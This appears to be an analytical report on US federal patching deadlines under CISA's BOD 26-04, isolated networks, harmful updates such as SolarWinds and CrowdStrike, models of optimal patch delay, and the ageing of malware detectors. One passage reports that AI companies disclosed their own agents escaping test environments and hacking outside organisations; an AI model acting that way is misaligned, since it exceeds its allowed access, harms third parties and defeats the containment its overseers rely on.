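CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued on 10 June, requires US civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous software flaws within three days. One of the missile defence facilities gave its staff seven days. The CISA order is a binding operational directive, which federal agencies must follow by law. It does not apply to the Pentagon's secret networks, because CISA has no authority over them.

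According to FedRAMP, the government's security-approval programme for cloud services, agencies had until 7 August to update their policies. They must start fixing flaws within the new deadlines by 7 December 2026, 180 days after the directive, so it is too early to know how many will meet them.

### Four questions

The deadline for each flaw on each machine depends on four questions:

- Can untrusted people reach the machine over a public network such as the internet?
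- Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have already used?
- Can an attacker reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets to breaking in?
- Does a successful attack give total control of the software, or only partial control?

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists the deadlines for all 16 combinations of answers:

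| Type of flaw | Exposed, not in KEV | Unexposed, not in KEV | Exposed, in KEV | Unexposed, in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatable, total control | 3 days | 60 days | 3 days and a search | 3 days and a search |
| Automatable, partial control | 14 days | 60 days | 3 days | 14 days |
| Not automatable, total control | 14 days | Next upgrade | 3 days and a search | 14 days |
| Not automatable, partial control | 60 days | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |

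The search is a forensic check for signs that an attacker has already broken in, since a patch does not remove an intruder. "Next upgrade" means the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, which may be years away.

Suppose a newly disclosed flaw gives attackers total control of a web server, and a script can find and attack vulnerable servers automatically. An agency runs the same software on its public website and on an internal server that outsiders cannot reach. The agency has 3 days to fix the website and 60 to fix the internal server. On day 10, CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue because attackers have started using it. The agency now has 3 days to fix the internal server instead of the remaining 50, and staff must also search it for intruders.

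For the worst type of flaw, the deadline for an unexposed system is 20 times longer than for an exposed one until attacks begin, after which the deadlines are the same. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that removing a system from the internet can change its deadline, so an agency can gain time by reducing its exposure.

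Carpenter (2026) points out in *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* that the directive does not use the severity scores by which most organisations rank flaws. He adds that the deadlines are in calendar days, so a team that learns of an urgent flaw on Friday has to fix it by Monday. Few flaws should be that urgent. According to the security company Tenable, CISA analysed the systems of a large civilian agency and found that 1% of the vulnerability instances had a three-day deadline.

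### Applying the table to an isolated network

CISA's exclusions depend on what a system is for and who runs it, so an air-gapped laboratory network at a civilian agency would normally come under the directive as unexposed equipment. It would have at least 60 days to patch any flaw outside the KEV catalogue. The monthly courier in the earlier example, with a longest lag of 45 days, could meet that limit unless a delivery was incomplete.

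The shorter limits are much harder to meet. If they run from the patch's release, the weekly courier's average lag of 18.5 days would exceed the 14-day limit, and the continuous diode would only just meet it. None of the three routes could meet the three-day limit at its normal pace. An extra courier trip would avoid the wait for the next delivery, but two days of checking and one of travel would use up all three days before anyone tested the patch. With a diode, staff would have one day to test and install the patch instead of the usual 12.

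New catalogue entries also have to reach the network. A site that imports the catalogue once a month has only a 10% chance of receiving a new entry within three days. The catalogue is a small structured list, so a site with a diode could import it every day. CISA also publishes answers to the questions about automation and control, and staff on the isolated side can answer the exposure question themselves. They could then work out every deadline without telling anyone outside what software they run. Carpenter warns that the published answers have not traditionally covered every flaw, and that few if any commercial scanners supported this method in June.

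The search for intruders can start before the patch arrives. According to Inside Privacy's summary of CISA's guidance, staff identify the affected systems within 2 hours of a catalogue entry, collect evidence from system memory before patching, and produce a report within 72 hours. An isolated site could follow most of that schedule if it had the tools and trained people there.

### What binds national security systems

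"National security system" is a US legal category that covers classified systems and those used for military or intelligence work. Butera, a CISA official quoted by AFCEA, confirmed that the agency's authority extends only to the civilian executive branch, but encouraged everyone else to treat its directives as best practice. Even within that branch, the directive covers a department's ordinary office network but not its classified network.

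Two days after CISA issued the directive, President Trump signed a separate memorandum on national security systems, according to National Law Review's *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems* (2026). *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* rescinds the White House's *Memorandum on Improving the Cybersecurity of National Security, Department of Defense* (2022), which had given the NSA director more authority over these systems.

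Under the new memorandum, agencies must obey directives from the Committee on National Security Systems, whose members come from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the White House budget office and the NSA. The NSA's director can also issue emergency directives in response to a substantial threat. The committee had until 10 September to decide which of the NSA's existing binding directives to keep and, where appropriate, incorporate into its own directives.

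The memorandum sets no deadline for patches. It makes the standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) the minimum unless the committee decides otherwise, and it requires each agency to update its inventory of national security systems every year. That inventory would list whole systems, so a patching team could not learn from it alone which programs run on them.

Military networks are also subject to orders from US Cyber Command. DoD (2020), an instruction on managing vulnerabilities, lets the command order specific fixes and disconnect systems from the Pentagon's network. The armed services and defence agencies must carry out those orders but set their own schedules for other patches. DoD (2023), a manual on cybersecurity procedures, requires them to have a process for acting on vulnerability alerts and patching directives.

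The 2020 instruction sets no general deadline for patching, so any deadline comes from a particular order or a local schedule. Few of these deadlines are public, apart from the one in the 2017 alert and those for one facility in the missile defence audit.

The same instruction uses the severity scores that CISA has dropped. The scoring system lets staff adjust a score for their own network, so isolation can lower a flaw's priority, but the instruction doesn't specify how many extra days to allow for isolation. DoD also requires the services and agencies to calculate their mean time to patch, so the Pentagon should have some of the figures missing from the public audits. An average would not show how much of the delay came from moving patches into the isolated network, though.

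### The evidence for haste

CISA (2026) justified the directive partly by saying that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes, but its announcement gave no figure for that time. Carpenter says that attackers publicly exploit only about 1% of catalogued flaws. In his view, the number of flaws has been rising and the time to exploitation shrinking for decades, since well before AI had much effect on either.

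The six critical flaws from 2023 that Kodituwakku and colleagues tracked give a rough idea of how soon attacks follow disclosure. For five of the flaws, the first indicators appeared 2 to 12 days after disclosure. Attackers were probably active by then and may have started sooner. A site that took the full 14 days to patch would have been too late for all five, while one that patched within three days might have been in time for some. Six severe flaws are a small and unrepresentative sample. The Pentagon's inspector general now warns of attacks within hours, in which case even three days would often be too long.

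Some flaws enter the catalogue long after their discovery. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) describes six that CISA added in August, including one from 2015 and another from 2019. Four had a two-week deadline and two had three days. A site that had patched the older flaws when the fixes came out would have had nothing left to do for them.

The number of flaws may be rising quickly. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who heads both DISA and the Pentagon's cyber defence command, said in September that the number of zero-days had grown tenfold, according to DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026). The article doesn't give the number of zero-days or the period over which it grew. His figure is consistent with the inspector general's warning about flaws found by AI, but neither shows how many patches a site will receive. Vendors often fix many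 flaws in a single update, so the number of files to transfer may not grow tenfold.

There is stronger evidence of what AI agents can do than of how often attackers use them. DefenseScoop reports that several AI companies have disclosed that their own agents escaped test environments and hacked outside organisations. Anthropic disclosed its fourth such incident on 9 September. Attackers could presumably get agents to do the same. CISA's November alert confirmed that attackers already use such tools. They use them against the same vulnerabilities as before, so existing patches still help.

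### More patches and faster attacks

A larger number of patches and a faster attacker cause different problems for an isolated network. More patches use up the staff's capacity to check, test and approve them. Suppose a team can process an average of c patches a month and receives a. If patches arrive at random and the work on each varies in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from a patch's arrival to its completion:

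T = 1 / (c − a) months

For a team that can process 60 patches a month, the results are:

| Patches received per month | Average time to completion |
|---|---|
| 50 | 3 days |
| 57 | 10 days |
| 59 | 30 days |
| 60 or more | Keeps growing |

An 18% rise in patches, from 50 to 59, makes the delay ten times longer. The team may see little change for years and then fall badly behind within months. Adding a second team or testing several patches at once would solve the problem, but a faster courier would not.

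Faster attacks leave less time to install each patch, even if the number of patches stays the same. Suppose attackers used to begin attacking 30 days after a patch came out and now begin after 3. The site with a weekly courier takes 18.5 days on average to install a patch, so it used to finish 11.5 days before the attacks began and now finishes 15.5 days after. Hiring more testers would only partly help, because waiting, checking and travel already take 6.5 days. The site also needs a faster delivery route and officials who can approve an urgent patch the same day.

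Automated repair might save some of the testing and installation time, but Stanton will not allow an agent on his network unless its operators understand what it is doing. An unexpected change to a setting could cut off a soldier's radio in combat.

The two problems combine when many of the new patches are urgent. If CISA's figure of 1% applied to patches, a site that received 50 a month would get an urgent one every two months and could send a special courier for it. A site that received 500 a month would get one every six days, so special trips would be more frequent than a weekly service. This is only a rough guide, because CISA counted vulnerability instances, and one flaw can appear on many machines. It suggests that a site can manage with occasional special trips if few of its patches are urgent, but needs a permanent link if many are.

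### Whether isolation justifies longer deadlines

CISA's table supports longer deadlines for isolated networks, since it allows 60 days for an unexposed machine and 3 for an exposed one. Carpenter agrees. He says the vast majority of exploitation happens on public-facing systems, and attackers are far less likely to exploit flaws as they move around inside a network. He cites no data, and the comparison is difficult to make because many researchers watch for attacks on the internet, but usually only the owner of an internal network can see what happens there. A flaw that attackers used only on a secret network might never appear in a public catalogue.

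An air gap also slows the attacker. An AI agent running on a model in an outside data centre cannot direct an attack on a network it has no connection to. The attacker has to get malicious code in, perhaps on a USB drive, and the code has to work without further instructions. An exploit written within hours of a vulnerability's disclosure may therefore take weeks to reach the network.

The argument against longer deadlines assumes that an intruder is already inside the network. Stanton says the military has put off network maintenance for three decades and can no longer defer patches. He says defenders used to concentrate on critical flaws, but an attacker can now use AI to combine several apparently insignificant ones and do serious damage. CISA's table considers each flaw separately. A flaw on an isolated machine can wait for the next upgrade if it gives an attacker partial control and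 its exploitation cannot be automated, however many similar flaws the machine has.

The 2015 flaw that CISA added in August supports this side. It affects libuser, a Linux program library, and only an attacker who is already on the machine can use it. CISA lists only flaws that attackers have used, so someone evidently got in and then exploited an old weakness. One example does not show how common this is, but an intruder at the missile defence facilities that failed their audit could also have had old weaknesses to exploit.

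The two arguments concern different parts of the risk. Isolation reduces the chance that an attacker gets in, while a backlog of flaws increases what the attacker can do afterwards. Suppose an intruder has to complete three steps to reach secret data, each step offers n unpatched flaws, and each flaw works with probability q. If e is the yearly chance of a break-in and the flaws are independent, the yearly chance of losing the data is

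P = e × [1 − (1 − q)^n]³

With invented values of q = 10%, e = 2% for an isolated network and e = 50% for a connected one, the results are:

| Unpatched flaws at each step | Isolated network | Connected network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.08% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 14% |

If both networks have the same backlog, the isolated one is always 25 times safer. But an isolated network with four flaws at each step is at greater risk than a connected one with one flaw per step, even though a break-in is far less likely. Other values would change how many unpatched flaws it takes, but with enough of them the isolated network can lose its advantage.

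Isolation is therefore a good reason to allow 60 days to patch a new flaw, but not to leave it unpatched until an upgrade that has no date. A site could keep CISA's 60-day limit and set its own deadline, perhaps a year, for everything in the "next upgrade" group. In the meantime, it can divide the network into segments to stop an intruder from moving between them, as recommended by Claroty, which sells security for industrial systems.

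The three-day limit for unexposed machines is harder to justify on an air-gapped network. CISA classes both an air-gapped machine and an office computer behind a firewall as unexposed, although a phishing email can give an attacker control of the office computer within minutes. An air-gapped site could reasonably take 14 days to install the patch if it starts searching for intruders as soon as it learns of the attacks and restricts incoming media until it has finished.

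## Two harmful updates and the case for waiting

Patching deadlines reflect the risk of each day without a patch, but installing one is also risky because an update can contain a serious fault or even an attacker's code. A site that waits may learn of the problem from someone else first. A wait of 78 minutes would have been enough to avoid the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, while avoiding the SolarWinds compromise of 2020 would have taken a wait of almost nine months.

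### A backdoor with a valid signature

The software company SolarWinds makes Orion, which organisations use to monitor their networks. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service used Orion to breach several US federal agencies, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. The attackers had entered SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019. That October they apparently tested whether they could alter Orion while the company was building it, and from 20 February 2020 they inserted a working backdoor, according to SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*.

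SolarWinds then signed the altered files, unaware of the change. The backdoor would therefore have passed signature and hash checks both at the boundary of an isolated network and on arrival, and a guard's malware scanner would not have detected it.

A short test would have missed it too. FireEye, the security company that uncovered the campaign, reported in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) that the backdoor did nothing until its file was 12 to 14 days old. It then looked for analysis tools and stopped if it found any. Otherwise, it looked up a SolarWinds internet address to check for a connection before contacting the attackers in traffic that resembled Orion's ordinary usage reports.

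The seven-day test in the earlier courier example would have ended before any of this began. A longer test on the isolated network would have lacked the internet connection that the backdoor required. The best chance of catching it was to run a connected test machine on the low side for three weeks or more. A separate device would have recorded every address the machine looked up, but someone would still have had to notice one unfamiliar domain among them.

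FireEye published its findings on 13 December 2020, 264 days after SolarWinds signed one of the affected files. Before then, SolarWinds, a customer and two security companies had investigated suspicious activity together without finding the cause. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the company's own Orion server contacted the attackers' domain on 29 September and downloaded more malware on 5 October. The company's security software blocked the malware, and its staff told SolarWinds but thought the incident was isolated.

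With the monthly courier's average lag of 30 days, a site would have installed the March file in late April, so the delay would not have protected it. Much slower updating might have helped, because the attackers removed their code from SolarWinds' systems in June. A site that updated in January and then not until the autumn could have skipped the affected versions. SolarWinds notified about 33,000 customers and believed that fewer than 18,000 had installed an affected version, according to the company filing quoted in Paganini's (2020) *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted*. Some of the rest may have escaped because they updated slowly.

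Isolation would have protected a network better than delay. The attackers chose which victims to pursue after the backdoor contacted them. By early January 2021, investigators had identified fewer than ten US agencies that the attackers had pursued, according to a joint statement from the FBI and other agencies published by CISA (2021). The backdoor could not have made contact from an air-gapped network, but it disabled certain security services before it checked for a connection, so an isolated machine might still have lost part of its protection.

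Other malicious updates do damage without instructions from outside. Unit 42 notes that in 2017 attackers used an update to the Ukrainian financial program MeDoc to spread NotPetya, a destructive worm. An air gap would not have stopped NotPetya if staff had carried that update across.

### A faulty file that crashed millions of machines

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a security program with a component in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating it. New sensor versions go through long tests, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Small content files, which describe suspicious behaviour for the sensor to detect, went out quickly, and customers could not delay them. These files contain configuration data rather than code,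 so they are closer to a list of signatures than to a patch.

The fault dated from February 2024, when sensor version 7.11 added a way to detect the misuse of named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The feature's definition had 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Nobody noticed, because the tests and the first four sets of matching rules all accepted anything in field 21, so the sensor never had to read it. On 19 July a new set of rules required a specific value in that field. The sensor tried to read the missing value, ran past the end of its list in memory and crashed Windows.

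CrowdStrike's validation program had approved the file because the program also expected 21 inputs. A guard that used the same definition would have approved it too, because a format check does not show whether a file will crash the software that reads it.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. About 99% of the sensors were back online ten days later. Machines that were offline during those 78 minutes were not harmed.

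Almost any delay would therefore have been enough to avoid the faulty file. A site that fetched its content files once a day at a random time would have had about a 5% chance of picking it up (78 minutes out of 1,440). If it had, a single Windows test machine would probably have crashed within minutes, because the sensor applied the new rules the next time Windows reported communication between programs. The low-side team would have known about the withdrawal by the time it had prepared another batch.

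Staying a version or two behind on the sensor did not protect customers, because the content file reached them anyway. Only those whose version dated from before February were protected. CrowdStrike now releases new content in stages, starting with a small group of machines, and lets customers decide when and where to install it. Customers who wait are protected by those who install first, but they go without the newest detection rules in the meantime.

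### Calculating the best wait

A simple model can weigh the risk of a bad update against the risk of an attack. Let B be the expected harm of installing an update at once, meaning the chance that it is defective multiplied by the damage it would do. As other people find defects and vendors withdraw bad updates, this harm falls with a time constant of t days, so about 37% of it remains after t days and 14% after 2t. Let a be the expected harm from attacks for each day without the update. The total expected harm of waiting w days is

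H(w) = B × e^(−w/t) + a × w

At first, each extra day removes more risk of a bad update than it adds in risk of attack. The best time to install comes when the two are equal:

best wait = t × ln(B / (a × t))

If B is no larger than a × t, the site should install at once. The next table uses illustrative values of t = 5 and B = 10, in any unit that measures both kinds of harm.

| Attack harm per day (a) | Best wait | Expected harm with the best wait | Expected harm if installed at once |
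|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26 days | 0.3 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 15 days | 2.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.5 days | 8.5 | 10 |
| 2 or more | None | 10 | 10 |

When the likelihood of attack rises from 0.1 to 1, the best wait falls from 15 days to 3.5 days, and waiting reduces harm by 15% instead of 80%.

The best wait also depends on how quickly defects come to light. With B = 10 and a = 0.1, raising t from 5 days to 20 lengthens the best wait from 15 days to 32. But if t is 100 days or more, the site should not wait at all, because attacks during a wait long enough to expose the defect would do more harm than the defect itself. This is the problem with a backdoor like the one in Orion, so a site has to limit the damage by other means, such as blocking the monitoring server's outgoing connections.

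Testing lowers B directly. If a site's own tests caught 80% of the expected harm, the best wait in the second row would fall by eight days, to about seven. In the third row, the best wait would fall to zero, so the site should install the update as soon as the tests finish.

The model assumes that defects are discovered at a steady proportional rate, that attacks do the same expected harm every day, and that news of defects reaches the site when it reaches others. It also depends on other people installing the update first.

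### How often security patches fail

In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) tried to measure the risk of a bad patch. They examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public catalogue of software flaws, 112 of which had patches. Vendors replaced or withdrew 20 of those patches (18%), and three of the replacements were also faulty.

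Their rule is to patch as soon as the expected cost of patching is no higher than the expected cost of leaving the flaw open. If applying a patch costs almost nothing in itself, and a break-in costs C times as much to repair as a failed patch, the rule becomes

p(patch fails) ≤ C × p(break-in)

The chance that a patch is bad falls as others use it without trouble, while the chance of a break-in rises as attack tools spread. Assuming an 18% chance that a new patch fails, a site that considered a break-in five times as bad as a failed patch would install the patch at once if it put the chance of a break-in at 3.6% or more.

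Vendors took a median of 17.5 days to announce that a patch was faulty, and 500 days at the longest. The curve of resolved problems bent at about 10 and 30 days after release, so Beattie and colleagues suggested patching at one of those two points. A 10-day wait is shorter than the median, though, so it would have avoided at most half of the bad patches.

These results suggest that defects emerge more slowly than the five-day time constant implies. An exponential curve with a median of 17.5 days has a time constant of about 25 days. With that time constant and B = 10, the best wait would be 35 days if a = 0.1, but if a = 1 the site should install at once. But the curve fits poorly because a few very late discoveries raised the average to 64 days.

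Twenty bad patches are few data points for locating two bends in a curve. The count also includes some that were harmless at first. The researchers counted one Microsoft patch as bad from the start, although it caused trouble only after a later service pack came out. They could not estimate the risk of a break-in from public data and told administrators to judge it locally, since a private server behind a firewall is less likely to be attacked than a controversial public website. They also joked that their advice would work less well if everyone followed it.

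### Update strategies against state-level attackers

In *Software Updates Strategies*, Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022) studied how much delaying updates matters against advanced persistent threats, the skilled and often state-backed groups that pursue chosen targets. They manually compiled a database of 86 groups and about 350 campaigns between 2008 and 2020 from more than 500 public reports. Fewer than half of the campaigns exploited a software flaw. Of the 162 that did, 119 used only flaws that were already public, so prompt patching could in principle have stopped many of them.

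The researchers then collected the release dates of updates for five Windows products: Office 2016, Acrobat Reader, Flash Player, Adobe Air and the Java runtime. For each month, they compared the version an organisation would have had under a given update policy with the versions each campaign could exploit, and counted a match as a compromise.

| Policy | Updates in 12 years | Chance that a campaign succeeds |
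|---|---|---|
| Every version, at once | 360 | 22–58% |
| Every version, 1 month late | 357 | 58–64% |
| Every version, 3 months late | 350 | 72–75% |
| Every version, 7 months late | 337 | 86–88% |
| Only after a published flaw, 1 month late | 44 | 61–67% |
| Only after a published flaw, 3 months late | 44 | 74–76% |
| Only after a published flaw, 7 months late | 44 | 85–86% |

The figures are ranges because most reports give only the month of an attack. The lower figure applies if updates released in the same month as an attack came before it, and the higher figure applies if they came after. The difference is very large for an organisation that updates at once, so the data cannot show whether three days is much better than 14, which is the choice CISA's deadlines present.

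An organisation that needs a month for testing does almost as well installing only the versions that fix published flaws as installing every version, with 12% of the updates. This may be the study's most useful result for an isolated network, because each skipped version means less to carry, inspect and test, and one less chance to import a backdoor. The saving will shrink if AI tools find so many flaws that nearly every version fixes one.

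A later paper, *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (2023), goes further, arguing that strategies with a one-month testing delay are often statistically indistinguishable, that software makers use updates to shift liability onto customers, and that updates are not the way to improve security. The table does not support such a broad conclusion. Extending the delay from one month to seven raises the chance of compromise from about 60% to nearly 90%, which is a strong argument against letting patches pile up.

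The study is also limited to publicly reported campaigns, and the five products account for 44% of those that exploited flaws. It treats every campaign as active from its first appearance until 2020, which overstates the number of attacks an old version would have faced.

The figures apply even less directly to isolated networks. Attackers used targeted phishing emails in 252 campaigns, but removable media in only one and a compromised supplier in five. None of those five exploited a software flaw, so patching would not have stopped them. The low counts suggest that few attackers can reach an isolated network, although victims there have good reason not to publish what happened.

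### Delays for new software packages

Programmers have recently begun to build waiting periods into their tools. Update bots can propose a new version of an open-source package within a day of its release, so an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can reach many projects quickly. On 31 March 2026, someone used a compromised account on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, to publish malicious versions of axios that installed a remote-access trojan.

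In July 2025, GitHub added a "cooldown" setting to its update bot, Dependabot, which makes it ignore a new version for a chosen number of days. The package managers npm, pnpm, Yarn, Bun and uv have similar options. Another bot, Renovate, introduced a delay in 2019 because publishers could withdraw an npm package within 72 hours of publishing it, which might break projects that had already adopted it.

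*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them, or 9%, had adopted the delay at some point. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases where the researchers could find one. Of the configurations with a general delay, 64.3% used seven days. Warnings from automatic checking tools had prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, so many projects were probably following a tool's advice rather than choosing a delay themselves. One project misspelled the setting, so its four-day delay had no effect.

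Tanaka and colleagues measured adoption but did not test whether waiting works. Its effectiveness depends on how quickly people find malicious packages. If they found half of the remaining ones each day, a seven-day wait would avoid more than 99% of them, but if finding half took a week, it would avoid only half. A patient attacker can also plan for the delay. In 2024, someone planted a backdoor in the compression software XZ Utils after a long effort to win its maintainer's trust.

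Beattie and colleagues' joke about everyone waiting applies less to malicious packages than to faulty patches. Security researchers and automatic scanners can examine a package as soon as it appears, so they may find malicious code even if every project waits a week to use it. A fault like CrowdStrike's usually appears only when someone runs the update in realistic conditions.

### Faster attacks and isolated networks

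The old advice to wait 10 or 30 days made more sense when attackers took weeks to exploit a new flaw. Waiting does no harm until attacks begin, so the best wait is at least that long. In the model with a = 1, if attacks begin after 30 days, the best wait is 30 days, by which time almost all defects in the update would have been found. If attacks begin within hours, as the Pentagon's inspector general now warns, the best wait is 3.5 days, and even then the expected harm rises from almost nothing to 8.5.

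Faster attacks also make the higher figures in Di Tizio and colleagues' table more realistic. By those figures, an organisation that installs each update during the month of its release would have a 58% chance of being compromised by a campaign aimed at it, barely lower than if it waited another month. The case for a long wait therefore no longer holds for dangerous flaws on exposed machines. It remains strong for updates that fix no security flaw, because delaying them doesn't help attackers.

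Isolation restores part of the case for waiting because it lowers a. In the earlier example a break-in was 25 times less likely on an isolated network than on a connected one. Applying that invented ratio to the model gives these results:

| | Connected network | Isolated network |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack risk | 15 days | 31 days |
| Attacks ten times as likely | 3.5 days | 20 days |

B may also be higher on an isolated network, which would lengthen the wait further. Sonatype points out that when a bad component has already crossed, staff can't replace it until the next transfer. That takes days at a site with weekly deliveries and perhaps three months at one that treats each transfer as exceptional. If the slower repair doubled B, the best wait would grow by 3.5 days.

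Most isolated sites do not need to delay updates deliberately to reach these figures. The weekly courier in the earlier example already takes an average of 18.5 days from release to working installation, and the monthly courier takes 30. With a continuous diode the average is 14 days, so a site might hold routine updates for another week. It should not delay a patch for a flaw that attackers are already using, unless it has good reason to think they cannot reach the machine.

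The delay protects a site only if the people who install the updates hear about defects. While a patch is still on the low side, staff there can watch for reports that it is faulty. Once it has crossed, the vendor may withdraw it during two weeks of testing without anyone on the isolated network knowing. A site with a diode can send a daily list of withdrawn updates for installers to check before they begin. A site that relies on a courier can pass on warnings by telephone, since a warning about a public patch reveals nothing secret.

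## How detection models age without fresh data

Delayed updates weaken detection as well as patching. A malware detector that is never updated usually catches a smaller share of new malware over time, because attackers keep changing their code. How quickly it declines depends on how it works, and modern defensive systems combine several types of detector.

### Parts that age at different speeds

| Part | What makes it out of date | Source of a refresh |
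|---|---|---|
| Signatures and rules | Malware that matches none of them | Outside, often daily |
| Vulnerability database | New flaws and corrected records | Outside, often daily |
| Baseline of normal activity | Changes in the local network | The network's own logs |
| Malware classifier | New kinds of malware and of legitimate software | Outside, as a new model or new training data |
| Language model | Anything that happened after its training data end | Outside, as a new model or, in part, a database it can search |

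Signatures need updating most often. Sophos's endpoint security product checks for new detection content every hour, although new content appears less often.

The baseline, a statistical record of what each user and machine normally does, is the only part that an isolated network can refresh entirely from its own data, but it still ages. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) points out that both attacks and normal background traffic change. After a reorganisation, an old baseline will raise alarms about people doing their new jobs. Relearning the baseline too readily is also risky, because the new one may include an intruder's activity.

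Baselines also detect attacks poorly on their own. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated attacks on a large company's systems. Baselines learned from 12 hours of activity found 56% of the attacks but raised 317 false alarms a day. When limited to ten false alarms a day, they found 7%. A system that combined tuned rules with a map of connected users, machines and programs found 71% within the same limit.

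Tuned rules can also miss types of attack that weren't used to tune them. Canale's complete system found 61% of the attacks in the main test but only 17% of the attack types left out of tuning. Its last stage was a recent language model, Google's Gemini 4, which did not make up for rules fitted to older attacks.

### Concept drift and time-ordered tests

Concept drift is change over time in the data a model receives, which makes the patterns it learned less accurate. Some drift is unintentional, as when programmers adopt a new compiler, but much of the drift in malware is deliberate. According to *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services such as VirusTotal, then modify the code until no scanner detects it.

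Many early studies hid this problem by mixing old and new files at random before dividing them into training and test sets. A classifier could then train on malware from 2016 and face its close relatives from 2015 in the test. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three rules for a realistic test:

- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- The malicious and legitimate files in each test period must come from the same dates, or the classifier may simply learn to tell old programs from new ones.
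- The test must contain a realistic share of malware, which they put at about 10% for Android apps.

They scored classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of malware caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

To summarise performance over time, they introduced the area under time, or AUT. It averages each pair of neighbouring monthly scores, then averages the results. For N monthly scores f₁ to f_N,

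AUT = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f_(N−1) + f_N)/2] / (N − 1)

Scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 over three months give an AUT of 0.7. A classifier that stayed perfect throughout would score 1.

The researchers collected 129,728 Android apps, trained three classifiers on those from 2014 and tested them on each month of 2015 and 2016. In random tests, a classifier called Drebin had an F1 of 0.91 and another, MaMaDroid, had 0.83. In time order, their AUTs were 0.58 and 0.32. A neural network did best, with 0.64. The researchers then tried updating Drebin and MaMaDroid every month with newly labelled apps, choosing those the classifier was least sure about:

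| Share of new apps labelled | Apps labelled in two years | Drebin AUT | MaMaDroid AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Labelling a tenth of the apps gave almost the full benefit of labelling them all. At 80 apps a day, a quoted estimate for an average company's analysts, that would take 90 days instead of 900. However, the extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), warns that even retrained classifiers may perform inconsistently over time.

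### Detection rate against months without retraining

*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) provides data for a rough ageing curve. The researchers collected more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained classifiers on those from 2013 and 2014. The best classifier caught 98.3% of malware from the same two years, 49.5% from 2016 and 2017, and 35.9% from 2018 onwards.

The training data ended in November 2014, about 25 months before the midpoint of the 2016–2017 test. If the detection rate fell by the same proportion r each month,

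98.3% × (1 − r)^25 = 49.5%

which gives r = 2.7%. The resulting estimates are:

| Months without retraining | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 1 | 96% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 6 | 83% |
| 12 | 71% |
| 24 | 51% |

Suppose a vendor issues a new classifier every six months, trained on data up to the day of release. On a connected network, the classifier would be three months old on average and would catch about 91% of new malware. At an isolated site, the monthly courier adds an average lag of 30 days, so the classifier would be four months old on average and would catch about 88%. If the vendor retrained every month instead, the isolated site's classifier would be six weeks old on average and would catch about 94%. In this example, monthly retraining would therefore improve detection more than eliminating the courier's lag.

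The real decline was much less smooth than the curve. F1 scores fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, partly recovered from 2019 to 2022, and fell again in 2024. The curve would also put detection at about 10% by the end of 2021, well below the 35.9% average for 2018 onwards, so it should not be extended beyond about the first two years. On another collection of Android apps, the same type of classifier declined less steeply, from an F1 of 86% to 67%, and then levelled off.

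Windows detectors vary just as widely. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) trained 30 of them on files from 2017 or earlier and tested them on files dated 2019 to 2022. The best, which used decision trees and file features chosen by experts, fell from an F1 of 0.99 to 0.78. MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, fell from 0.99 to 0.52, so a buyer could not have used the scores at release to choose between them. The leading detectors' scores fluctuated instead of declining steadily, perhaps partly because malware authors can fake the timestamps used to date the files.

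Over shorter periods, the loss can be modest. Canale trained a Windows detector on three months of files and tested it on each later month. In the last two months, it scored 0.962, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.995 for a retrained version. Malware families absent from its training data meanwhile grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware.

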